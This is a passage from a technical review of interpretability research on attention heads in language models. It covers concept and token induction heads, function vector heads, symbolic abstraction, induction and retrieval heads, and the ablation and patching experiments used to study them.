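To find out which tasks depend on which heads, the researchers gave the models a numbered list of ten foreign words, followed by English translations of the first nine. The model had to supply the tenth, and its answer counted as correct if the first token was right. In other versions, the model had to produce synonyms, antonyms, capitalized words, or exact copies of either English words or random tokens ("nonsense copying"). Each task had 1,024 prompts.

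They then mean-ablated the highest-ranked heads of one kind, in growing numbers, using average outputs from ordinary documents. The results for Llama 2 7B, relative to its original accuracy on each task, followed this pattern:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Large drop |
| Nonsense copying | Large drop | Little change |
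| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalizing English words | Little change | Little change |

Each ablation impaired performance on a task that the other left almost intact, so general damage to the model can't explain the results. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, as expected if one route is enough.

Because the concept score uses only names with several tokens, the two groups might differ in the length of the words they handle rather than in whether they copy meanings. Feucht and colleagues therefore repeated some of the ablations with words of fixed length. The same pattern appeared with single-token words, but ablating concept heads hurt translation less. Token heads may help with these words, since the last token of the word is also the next token.

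The separation was less clean in other models. Llama 3 8B seemed to use both kinds of heads for capitalization. In OLMo, removing concept heads also reduced nonsense copying. The separation was weakest in Pythia, where removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as nonsense copying. But in all four models, removing concept heads did much more damage to tasks that depend on meaning than to exact copying.

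The researchers have no firm explanation for the Pythia result. They point out that Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, so the two routes may not have fully separated. This is plausible, but Pythia also differs from the others in architecture and training data. Comparing earlier and later versions of a single model would be a better test.

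### Copying becomes paraphrasing

The researchers removed the top 32 token heads, about 3% of the heads in Llama 2 7B, then gave the model a sentence twice and asked it to copy it. The original begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". The model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines", and later changed "in many cases" to "many times". It kept most of the meaning but lost some of the exact words, much like the patient who read "canary" as "parrot".

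Llama 3 8B did something similar with code. After ablation, it rewrote a four-line loop that collected every second item of a list as an equivalent one-line expression. Llama 2 7B also produced a one-line version, but it was wrong. Pythia's paraphrase of the sentence strayed much further from the original and ended with the speaker "in agreement with" the lines. Pythia copied more faithfully when 16 heads were removed instead of 32 and more of the sentence was already written.

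These are single examples, and Feucht and colleagues don't report how often an ablated model paraphrases correctly. They chose 32 because it produced paraphrases without stopping the models from copying altogether. When the models had to reproduce a whole vocabulary list, the results varied even more. Llama 3 8B copied the words without their numbers, Llama 2 7B wrote sentences that used some of them, and OLMo and Pythia didn't copy any.

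### Which word, and in which language

An ablation shows that a task needs certain heads, but not what information those heads carry. If concept heads carry meaning that isn't tied to one language, copying their outputs into another prompt should change the meaning of the model's answer but not its language.

The researchers gave Llama 2 7B five examples of Spanish–Italian translation and then a Spanish word, such as "niño" ("child"). They saved the outputs of the top concept heads at the last token and inserted them at the end of a prompt that asked for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese. They repeated this for every token the model generated. The model often answered with the Chinese word for "child", although "child" didn't occur in the second prompt in any language.

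The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, or 8% of the total. In *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, a talk about this work, Feucht (2026) reports that the transplanted word then appeared almost 40% of the time. This is close to the model's ordinary accuracy at Japanese–Chinese translation, so the patch worked about as well as the model's Chinese allowed. The scoring was somewhat lenient, since an answer counted if it contained the right word or was part of it. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B and for two other sets of languages.

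Feucht and colleagues then repeated the experiment with FV heads, which they ranked by how well each restored a task. When they moved the outputs of these heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, Llama 2 7B still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian. FV heads thus changed the language of the answer, whereas concept heads had changed which word the model gave.

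The contrast is less complete than this pair of examples suggests. Patching FV heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. Patching concept heads worked least well from French–English to German–Russian, where patching FV heads worked best. English may be easier to switch to than Italian because these models learned mostly from English text. The failure with Italian also fits the finding of Laiyk and colleagues that most of the information in a translation vector is not specific to its target language.

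The two groups of heads also overlap a little. FV scores and concept-copying scores had a weak positive correlation in all four models, and in both Llama models the same head had the highest score on both by a large margin. Both experiments therefore moved this head's output, but moving the concept heads changed the word, while moving the FV heads changed the language. The result must therefore depend on the other heads in each group, not on the top head alone.

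Ablation would not have revealed this difference, because removing either FV heads or concept heads caused a large drop in performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. To translate "cheval", a model has to represent both what the word means and what to do with it, and the answer is wrong if either is missing.

### How the heads form in training

Feucht and colleagues used public snapshots of OLMo and Pythia to follow individual heads through training. Some of OLMo's top concept heads had high token-copying scores early on, before they became concept heads. This suggests that models may first learn to copy tokens and then convert some of the same heads to copy words. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

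Snapshots can show that one ability came before another, but not that the second depended on the first. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested for such a dependence by changing the training. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but for one they ignored the loss on every token that completed a repeated pair. For example, if "window p" had already occurred in the text, the model got no training signal from predicting "p" after a later "window". This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

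The altered model learned much less token copying. After 5,000 training steps, it continued repeated strings of random tokens correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%. Only one of the altered model's 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

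Concept heads and FV heads still developed. A model therefore doesn't need a large set of strong token induction heads before it can form concept heads, even if some heads in OLMo changed from one role to the other. The altered model kept some weak prefix matching, so the experiment doesn't rule out that concept heads build on it. The model could also still learn from the first token of a repeated word whenever a new word came before it. This would favor heads that help predict that a word is about to repeat, but not heads that copy the rest of its tokens.

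The same experiment is relevant to why Pythia shows a weaker pattern. Its models formed concept heads despite being trained on far less text than Pythia. A shortage of data may still affect how cleanly these heads separate from token heads.

### Semantic induction heads

An earlier paper, *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024), described heads that go beyond copying by attending to one word and promoting a related one. If a text describes a pen as something used for writing, such a head would later attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "writing". A token induction head attending to "pen" would promote "pen" itself, and a concept induction head would promote the word's meaning.

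They studied InternLM2-1.8B, using 1,000 paragraphs with labeled relations, such as "part of" and "used for". For each head, they selected positions where it attended mainly to the first word of a related pair. They then converted its output to token probabilities and kept only the amounts above the average for earlier words in the text. If $q_k$ is this amount for word k, and t is the related word, the relation index is

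$$a = \frac{q_t}{\sum_k q_k}$$

An index of 0.3 means that the related word received 30% of the total boost. The highest values for grammatical subjects and objects were close to 0.3, compared with less than 0.1 when the researchers replaced the related word with an arbitrary one. Between 5 and 15 heads represented each of the seven semantic relations.

Ren and colleagues also trained a model of about the same size from scratch. Some heads' relation indexes began to rise after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, when the model was starting to correctly answer simple classification tasks with examples in the prompt. They inferred that these heads play a crucial role in in-context learning. But many things change in a model at that stage, and the researchers did not disable the heads to see whether accuracy fell.

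Ren and colleagues also avoided the problem that concept induction heads solve. Most of the names and technical terms in the paragraphs took several tokens, so they replaced each one with a single capital letter. Their study shows that some heads link related tokens, but not how a model moves the meaning of a word that spans several tokens. A model could use both kinds of head.

### Arithmetic with word meanings

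If concept heads carry word meanings, their weights should be able to separate the meaning in a hidden state from everything else in it. When a head puts all its attention on one position, it multiplies the hidden state there by a fixed matrix, the product of its output weights O and value weights V. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added these matrices for the top 80 concept heads in Llama 2 7B:

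$$L = \sum_{h \in C_{80}} O_h V_h$$

Feucht and colleagues call L the concept lens, and they call the same sum over the top 80 token heads the token lens. When they applied the concept lens to the word "cardinals" and converted the result to tokens, they got words about sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the sentence "cardinals" appeared in.

The newer study used the lenses to test for a well-known property of older word vectors, that Athens − Greece + China is close to Beijing. The researchers ran the model on phrases such as "She travelled to Athens", took the hidden state at the last token, and multiplied it by L. They then checked whether the result of the arithmetic was closer to Beijing than to any other country or capital in the test. This worked 80% of the time with the concept lens and 47% with the raw hidden states. The concept lens was about as accurate as the model's own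 answers after five examples.

A toy example shows why the lens could help. Each word has three numbers: one for its country, one for whether it is a capital, and one for its first letter (A = 0, B = 1 and so on).

| Word | Country | Capital | First letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| China | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Beijing | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Athens − Greece + China gives (2, 1, −4). This is 5 units from Beijing but only about 4.1 from Athens, so the nearest word is wrong. Dropping the first-letter coordinate leaves (2, 1), which matches Beijing exactly. In the real errors, too, the nearest word was often one of the words in the sum.

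The token lens did better when the words were related by spelling. For sums such as coding − code + dance, Feucht and colleagues report about 80% accuracy with it, compared with about 30% for raw hidden states. Plural nouns worked with either lens, but plural verbs ("search", "searches") worked only with the token lens. This makes sense because making a noun plural changes its meaning, while a verb's ending mostly follows from its subject. Adding the matrices of all the model's heads did worse than the appropriate lens on most tasks, the exceptions being adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

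Both lens matrices use all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state, so neither lens strictly isolates a small part of it. But Feucht, Wallace and Bau could reduce the matrices to their 256 strongest dimensions without losing accuracy, which means the information needed for these tasks takes up only a small part of the space.

Opposites, for example, can't work this way, because no single shift leads both from a word to its opposite and back again. Results were also poor for relations in which many words share one answer, such as a word and its first letter.

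The researchers did this arithmetic on the hidden states, and the model may not do it on its own. Feucht and colleagues speculate that it does, in the MLPs of later layers. They cite a study of GPT-2 Medium in which adding some MLP outputs to the hidden state for "Poland" made the model answer "Warsaw". If the same happens in Llama 2 7B, concept heads would supply the word's meaning in a form that later layers can change by addition. Function vectors could also act on that meaning, but experiments so far have studied the two steps in different models.

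## Symbol abstraction, symbolic induction and retrieval heads

Concept induction heads copy word meanings, so they don't help with patterns of meaningless fragments. In the prompt "iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe", where slashes stand for line breaks, the first two lines follow the pattern ABA, so the next token should be "ks". If they had followed ABB, it would be "ixe".

This prompt comes from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which uses prompts made of random tokens so that a model can't rely on what it has learned about particular words. Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

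The researchers propose that language models complete such patterns in three stages, each with its own kind of attention head. Symbol abstraction heads identify a token's role in its line (A or B), symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads find the token that has that role.

### The example, stage by stage

The actual prompts have a caret between the tokens of a line, so the model gives its answer at the caret after "ixe".

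1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the last token of each complete line. At the second "iac", the query represents the token "iac". The keys also represent tokens, so the head attends to the first "iac". The value there represents a position in the line ("first") and not the token. The head therefore adds role A to the residual stream. It does the same at the second "ptest", although the token is different.
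2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the final caret. The query represents a place in the line, the one where the third token is due. The keys represent places too, so the head attends to the third token of each earlier line. The values there carry the roles from the first stage. Both are A, so the head's output is a prediction that the next role is A.
3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, also act at the final caret. The query now represents the predicted role, A. The keys at "ks" and "ixe" represent A and B, so the head attends to "ks". The value represents the token itself, which raises the logit of "ks".

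With ABB examples, the abstraction heads would attend to the second token of each line, the predicted role would be B, and the retrieval heads would attend to "ixe". The role works like a variable in a computer program, because it points to content that the model stores somewhere else. (In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) and many other papers, "retrieval head" means a head that copies facts from a long context.)

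### The abstractor

The idea for the first stage comes from the abstractor, a modified transformer that Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, designed to learn relations from less data. In an ordinary head, the values come from the content $x_j$ at each position, so the output at position i is

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v(x_j)$$

The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on how the tokens relate to each other, but the output also contains information about the tokens themselves. The abstractor replaces the values with vectors $s_j$ that identify a position or role and normally contain nothing about its content:

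$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j$$

Altabaa and colleagues call these vectors symbols. Suppose a head at the third token of a line puts all its attention on the first. An ordinary head would output $v(\text{iac})$ on one line and $v(\text{ptest})$ on the next, but an abstractor would output $s_1$ both times.

Besides sameness, a head can represent relations that hold in only one direction, because its queries and keys come from different matrices. Altabaa and colleagues gave 64 random vectors a hidden order and trained networks to judge which of two came first. The abstractor learned to order pairs it had not seen in training, but a network that could represent only symmetric relations did not learn the task at all.

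Altabaa and colleagues built this separation into their architecture. Llama's architecture doesn't enforce it, so any heads in Llama whose values ignore content must have learned to do so in training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found symbol abstraction heads in small transformers trained only on such patterns, though these models applied the rule through a rotation in the residual stream instead of symbolic induction and retrieval heads.

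### Attaching a role to a token

The third stage works only if the model has attached role A to "ks" and role B to "ixe". The researchers assume it does this by adding a label to the residual stream at each token. They base this assumption on *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, in which Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how models track which fact belongs to which person.

In their main task, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds matching labels, called binding IDs, to "Alice" and "France", and a different pair to "Bob" and "Thailand". It then answers by finding the country whose label matches Bob's. If $e_k$ is the k-th person and $a_k$ the k-th country, their hidden states are

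$$z(e_k) = f_E(e_k) + b_E(k), \qquad z(a_k) = f_A(a_k) + b_A(k)$$

The terms $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the binding ID. They depend on $k$ but not on the particular person or country.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second IDs in LLaMA 30B, then used it to swap the IDs of the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now matched each person with the other's country. Swapping the people's IDs had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length instead barely changed accuracy.

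The IDs are not specific to one task. On a task with three people and three countries, the model's accuracy was 88% when Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original IDs with ones estimated from the same task. It was still 71% with IDs from a task about colored shapes, compared with 33% for guessing. Swapping IDs worked better in larger models. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

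Labels of this kind become less reliable in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of facts such as "Ann loves pie". With 20 facts, a fact's place in the list controlled Gemma 2 2B's answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of its behavior in the middle. There the models relied more on the word in the question and on a direct pointer to the answer. This is probably not a problem for the retrieval stage, which has to choose between only two tokens in the last line.

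Models that process images may use a similar method. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that these models use an object's location to track which features belong to it.

### Separating roles from tokens

In the example, the answer is the token "ks" and its role is A. If patching a head changes the answer, the head could be carrying either one. The researchers separated the two by pairing the original prompt with two variants:

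| Prompt | Tokens | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| Different role | ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks | ABB | ks |
| Different token | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ixe ks | ABA | ixe |

The "different role" prompt has the same answer as the original, so patching a head that carries only the answer changes nothing. But if a head carries the role, patching it inserts B where the original had A. In the original prompt, B refers to "ixe", so the model should now favor "ixe".

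The "different token" prompt has the same rule as the original, so patching a head that carries only the role changes nothing. Patching a head that carries the answer itself should make the model favor "ixe".

A successful patch therefore favors "ixe" in both cases. The score measures how far it shifts the logits in that direction:

$$s = \big[f^*(\text{ixe}) - f^*(\text{ks})\big] - \big[f(\text{ixe}) - f(\text{ks})\big]$$

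Here f is a token's logit before patching and f* is its logit afterwards. Suppose patching a head raises the logit of "ixe" from 9 to 10 and lowers the logit of "ks" from 13 to 12.5. The score is −2.5 − (−4) = 1.5, even though "ks" is still the more likely answer.

To find symbol abstraction heads, the researchers patched from the "different role" prompt at the last token of each example. For symbolic induction heads, they patched from the same prompt at the final caret. For retrieval heads, they patched from the "different token" prompt, also at the final caret. They used 200 pairs of prompts for each kind of head and set the significance threshold so that the chance of any head in the model exceeding it by luck was less than 5%.

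### Results in Llama 3.1 70B

Llama 3.1 70B completed 95% of the patterns correctly after two examples. Few of its 5,120 heads had significant scores. As the researchers had predicted, the abstraction heads were in early layers, the symbolic induction heads in middle layers and the retrieval heads in late layers, with little overlap between the three kinds. Each head had a small effect, and even the strongest shifted the logits by only about 0.5 to 1.2.

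The attention patterns also matched the proposal:

- Abstraction heads attended from the last token of each example to the first token for ABA, and to the second for ABB.
- Symbolic induction heads attended from the final caret to the last token of each example.
- Retrieval heads attended from the final caret to "ks" for ABA, and to "ixe" for ABB.

The abstraction heads attended more sharply in the second example than in the first, which suggests that they benefit from earlier examples too.

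To find out what the queries, keys and values represent, the researchers compared them across prompts built from 40 sets of tokens. If a vector represents a role, it should be similar whenever the role is the same. If it represents a token, it should be similar whenever the token is the same. The table shows how well the measured similarities correlated with each prediction (role / token):

| Kind of head | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
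|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | – | – | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.35 |

Most of these figures fit the proposal. For example, the queries of retrieval heads represent roles, and their values represent tokens. The main exception is the keys of the abstraction heads, which correspond more closely to roles. Under the proposal, they should represent tokens, so that one "iac" can match another.

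A symbolic induction head could match the current role to an earlier copy of it, as token induction heads do with tokens, or it could match the current place in the line to the same place in earlier lines. ABA and ABB prompts can't distinguish these explanations, so the researchers used the longer patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The similarities fitted matching by place (0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys) better than matching by role (0.33 and 0.29), so symbolic induction is not simply token induction with roles instead of tokens. Matching by place also works for AABA, where the current role doesn't determine the next one because A is followed once by A and once by B.

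The researchers then trained a linear classifier to predict from the heads' outputs whether the rule was ABA or ABB, and tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. Its accuracy was 98.6% for abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads.

Finally, they disabled the heads of each kind in order of their scores, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to about zero in all three cases. When they disabled low-scoring heads from the same layers or random heads instead, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to get the same effect. The model therefore needs each of the three stages for this task. The researchers also found all three kinds of head in smaller Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but the evidence in GPT-2 was weak.

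### How function vectors form

Despite their name, symbolic induction heads are not the same heads as token induction heads. The correlation between their scores and prefix-matching scores across all the heads in Llama 3.1 70B was only 0.11. But they closely match the heads that produce function vectors. Todd and colleagues scored FV heads by patching the final token of the prompt, and the researchers also did this at the last token of each example:

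| Kind of head | FV score at the final token | FV score at the examples' last tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic induction | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Symbol abstraction | 0.06 | 0.47 |

These correlations suggest that a function vector forms in two steps. Abstraction heads first represent the relation within each example, at its last token. Symbolic induction heads then collect these representations at the end of the prompt, and their combined output is the function vector. This would help explain Wang and colleagues' finding that the examples' contributions add almost linearly. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes a similar sequence in Gemma 2 2B.

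The researchers calculated the FV scores on ABA and ABB prompts, so the correlation of 0.86 shows only that both methods find the same heads for this task. FV heads for antonyms or capitals may not work with roles. The FV effects were also small. No single head restored as much as one percentage point of probability, and the effects at the examples' last tokens were much smaller.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Melissa Wessel tested the connection by intervention. The function vector for ABA, which had raised Gemma 2 2B's zero-shot accuracy to 86%, should still work without the symbolic induction heads if it does the same job as they do. These are the accuracies for both rules:

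| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Function vector | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads disabled | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads disabled | 13.0% | 28.5% |

The vector fully replaced the seven symbolic induction heads for ABB, but only partly for ABA. It still needed the retrieval heads, as the three-stage account predicts. However, these results depend on multiplying the vector by 25. At its original strength, the vector gave only 2% accuracy on ABA. The vector also included the outputs of heads outside the symbolic induction stage.

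### The circuit with few or no examples

Llama 3.1 70B needs only two examples, which makes it hard to see how the heads respond as examples accumulate. Smaller models learn the patterns more gradually. Gemma 2 2B completed 17% of ABA patterns after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. Llama 3.1 8B started at 60% and Qwen3-4B at 27%.

Wessel found that mostly the same heads were important regardless of how many examples the model had seen. In Gemma, four of the top five symbolic induction heads were the same after one, two, four and ten examples, as were three of the top five heads of each of the other kinds. Their scores also increased with more examples. On ABB, the score of the strongest symbolic induction head rose from 0.9 to 7.4.

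Qwen was less consistent. Only one symbolic induction head was among the top five throughout, and its score fell from 3.5 after two examples to 1.7 after ten. Stronger signals in the same few heads therefore don't fully explain how this model improves.

Wessel also copied head outputs from ten-shot prompts into prompts with one example or none. Here is the accuracy on ABA. "New tokens" means that the ten-shot prompt followed the same rule but shared no tokens with the prompt that received the copied outputs.

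| Model and number of examples | No patch | Symbolic induction heads | Symbolic induction heads, new tokens | Retrieval heads | All circuit heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, one | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 86.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, none | 1.0% | 31.0% | 23.0% | 17.5% | 56.0% |
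| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 2.5% | 35.5% | 38.5% | 48.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, none | 0.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 15.5% | 44.0% |

Patching the same number of random heads changed accuracy by no more than 7.5 points. A prompt such as "ks ixe" has no correct answer without examples, so the last three rows show how often the model followed the rule of the ten-shot prompt. In Gemma, patching seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads made the model follow that rule 56% of the time. When the patch came from an ABB prompt instead, the model followed ABB 72.5% of the time.

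The last column may overstate what the circuit can do. The two prompts had the same query and answer in every condition except "new tokens", so the retrieval heads' outputs could have contained that answer. Wessel argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because patching retrieval heads alone did not work as well in Gemma. The "new tokens" column is stronger evidence, since those patches could not have contained the answer. They still raised accuracy in every case, though by only one point for Qwen without examples.

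The role of the abstraction heads is less clear. Patching them alone into one-shot prompts raised accuracy on ABA to 82% in Llama and 57% in Qwen, but only from 16.5% to 19.5% in Gemma. (Without examples, there are no complete lines in which to patch them.)

Wessel concludes that the circuit exists before the model sees any examples, and that examples strengthen the signal passing through it. Prompts don't change a model's weights, so the weights must already allow any computation the model uses. It is more informative that the later heads can already apply a rule when the prompt contains too few examples for the model to infer it reliably.

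### Letter strings and verbal analogies

ABA and ABB require only copying. The researchers therefore repeated the patching in Llama 3.1 70B with two tasks that involve other relations.

In letter-string analogies, the model had to shift one letter of a string by one place in the alphabet. The successor rule changes the last letter, as in "[i j k] [i j l]", and the predecessor rule changes the first, as in "[j k l] [i k l]". Both results begin with "i" and end with "l", but only the "l" is new under the successor rule and only the "i" under the predecessor rule, so the researchers could change a letter's role without changing the letter itself. After two examples, the model was right 99.2% of the time with the successor rule and 82.0% with the predecessor rule.

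The verbal analogies used synonyms and antonyms. "Idle" can complete "lazy :" as a synonym or "energetic :" as an antonym. When choosing between the correct word and the word the other relation would produce, the model chose correctly for 77.0% of synonyms and 88.4% of antonyms.

The researchers again found all three kinds of head in early, middle and late layers. But retrieval can't be the last step when the answer isn't in the prompt. With letter strings, the MLPs had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. The model may therefore first retrieve a letter from the query and then use the MLPs to move it along the alphabet.

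Different tasks depended on partly different heads. The table shows how well the heads' scores correlated between rules and between tasks:

| Comparison | Abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Successor and predecessor | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| ABA/ABB patterns and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
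| ABA/ABB patterns and verbal analogies | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| Letter strings and verbal analogies | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.05 |

The tasks shared some symbolic induction heads but mostly used different abstraction heads. This makes sense if abstraction heads detect particular relations, since recognizing two identical tokens is different from recognizing two opposites. Wessel found something similar in Gemma 2 2B, where the same symbolic induction head and retrieval head scored highest on both patterns and letter strings, but the main abstraction heads differed.

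The correlation of −0.63 is harder to reconcile with the proposal. A head that carries the relation should favor synonyms when its output comes from a synonym prompt and antonyms when it comes from an antonym prompt, so it should score highly in both directions. The negative correlation means heads tended to push the answer towards the same relation whichever prompt their output came from. The evidence that one mechanism handles all three tasks is therefore weakest for verbal analogies.

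### How symbolic the heads are

The researchers call these mechanisms symbolic because the representation of a role is the same whichever token fills it, and because the role points to a token stored elsewhere. The attention patterns and the retrieval heads' queries are good evidence for the pointing, but the representation is only approximately the same across tokens.

The abstraction heads' outputs still contain some information about the tokens. The classifier's accuracy of over 98% on new tokens shows that part of each output represents the rule independently of the tokens, but a classifier can also find information that the model doesn't use. Wessel's patches with new tokens are more direct evidence, because they changed the model's answers. In one-shot ABA prompts, they produced the same improvement as patches with matching tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 69% of it in Gemma and 52%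 in Qwen.

The roles were also less distinct when Llama 3.1 70B made a mistake. The correlation between the symbolic induction heads' outputs and the pattern expected for roles was 0.63 on correct answers and 0.49 on errors. Variables in a computer program do not become less distinct like this. The researchers leave open whether models perform symbolic operations exactly or only approximate them, and they point out that human reasoning also depends on its content.

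The main task can't fully settle the question, because A is always the first token in the line and B is always the second. A model could treat ABA as "copy the first token" and ABB as "copy the second", without representing roles more generally. Wessel similarly compares the task to copying within a three-column table. A stricter test would use roles that can appear in different positions, such as the giver and the receiver in sentences with varying word order.

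## Which attention heads few-shot accuracy depends on

To test whether a model relies on its FV heads when the prompt contains examples, researchers disable those heads and measure the model's accuracy on the same prompts. Yin and Steinhardt ran this test on token induction heads and FV heads in 12 models, and concluded that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on FV heads, especially in larger models.

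### Scoring the heads

Yin and Steinhardt gave two scores to every head in seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion) and Llama 2 7B. The induction score is the prefix-matching score, averaged over 1,000 random sequences. The FV score is Todd and colleagues' average indirect effect, measured on prompts with shuffled labels.

The FV score comes from few-shot prompts, so testing on the same tasks would favor the heads it selects. Yin and Steinhardt therefore split 37 existing tasks at random into 26 for scoring and 11 for testing. They added eight new tasks to the test set, bringing it to 19. In four of the new tasks, the model has to track which item belongs to which person or object.

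The study counted the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by FV score as FV heads, which is about 20 of each in Llama 2 7B. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. On average, FV heads were in slightly later layers than induction heads.

The two scores are related, however. In most models, the FV heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on FV score. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that help represent the task.

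### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model, replacing each head's output with its average over their task prompts. Ablating FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, and the difference was greater in larger models. But ablating induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads, and the gap between induction and FV heads narrowed as more heads were ablated. The two sets also overlapped more as they grew, so the same heads could have been responsible for both drops in accuracy.

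The ablations were repeated with exclusion to separate the effects of induction heads and FV heads. Removing induction heads left the top 2% of FV heads in place, and vice versa.

Suppose a model has 100 heads and the experimenter removes three. Ranked by induction score, the top heads are A, B, C and D. Ranked by FV score, they are B, E, F, A and G. The accuracies here are illustrative:

| Ablation | Protected heads | Removed heads | Accuracy |
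|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80% |
| Random heads | – | Any three | 77% |
| Induction heads | – | A, B, C | 58% |
| Induction heads, with exclusion | B, E | A, C, D | 77% |
| FV heads, with exclusion | A, B | E, F, G | 50% |

Most of the accuracy drop in the third row comes from removing B, which is both an induction head and the strongest FV head. Accuracy barely falls when B is kept and the other induction heads are removed, so the third row is weak evidence that the model needs induction heads in general.

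In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping FV heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping induction heads still hurt it substantially, and the gap between the two ablations widened with model size. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, removing either kind of head had a similar effect. The results were much the same when Yin and Steinhardt set the heads' outputs to zero or replaced them with the output of another head.

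The result for FV heads partly follows from how they were selected. The FV score selects heads that raise the probability of correct answers in few-shot prompts, while the induction score is based on attention to random tokens. Testing on separate tasks shows that the FV heads' importance carries over to new tasks, but the FV score is still more relevant to few-shot accuracy than the induction score.

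The exclusion also covers only the top 2%, so many of the remaining "pure" FV heads still have fairly high induction scores. A random sample normally includes some FV heads, which makes random ablation slightly more damaging, so this comparison could miss a small effect of pure induction heads.

Finally, heads in the same group can have opposing effects that cancel out, as Wang's writers and cancellers did. In the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model that Şahin and colleagues trained, two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the correct token less likely in a copying test. When Wang removed both kinds of head from Pythia 410M on the divisibility rules, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points even though the model's average preference for the correct answer fell by 0.14 nats. So the ablations show that the model doesn't need its pure induction heads for these tasks, but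 not that each of those heads has no effect.

### The opposite result for token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt also measured how the ablations with exclusion affected token-loss difference on 10,000 ordinary texts. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head did not do much more damage than removing random heads. In models with about 345 million parameters or more, removing induction heads did more damage than removing FV heads, although the gap shrank as models grew.

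This explains much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues, who based their case for induction heads on token-loss difference. Şahin and colleagues provide direct evidence that this measure mostly reflects copying. It rose suddenly early in training in their ordinary model, but got worse as training went on in an altered model that got no training signal from tokens completing a repeated pair. When they recalculated it using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be predicted by copying, the ordinary model showed no sudden rise, and the altered model did at least as well.

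The two measures can move in opposite directions during training. In Kapl and colleagues' three models with about 3 billion parameters, few-shot performance improved while token-loss difference declined, because the models' predictions improved more for early tokens than for late ones.

### FV scores and model size

Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in FV heads' scores with model size, though the scores might be expected to rise if these heads matter more in larger models. Induction scores were also similar across sizes.

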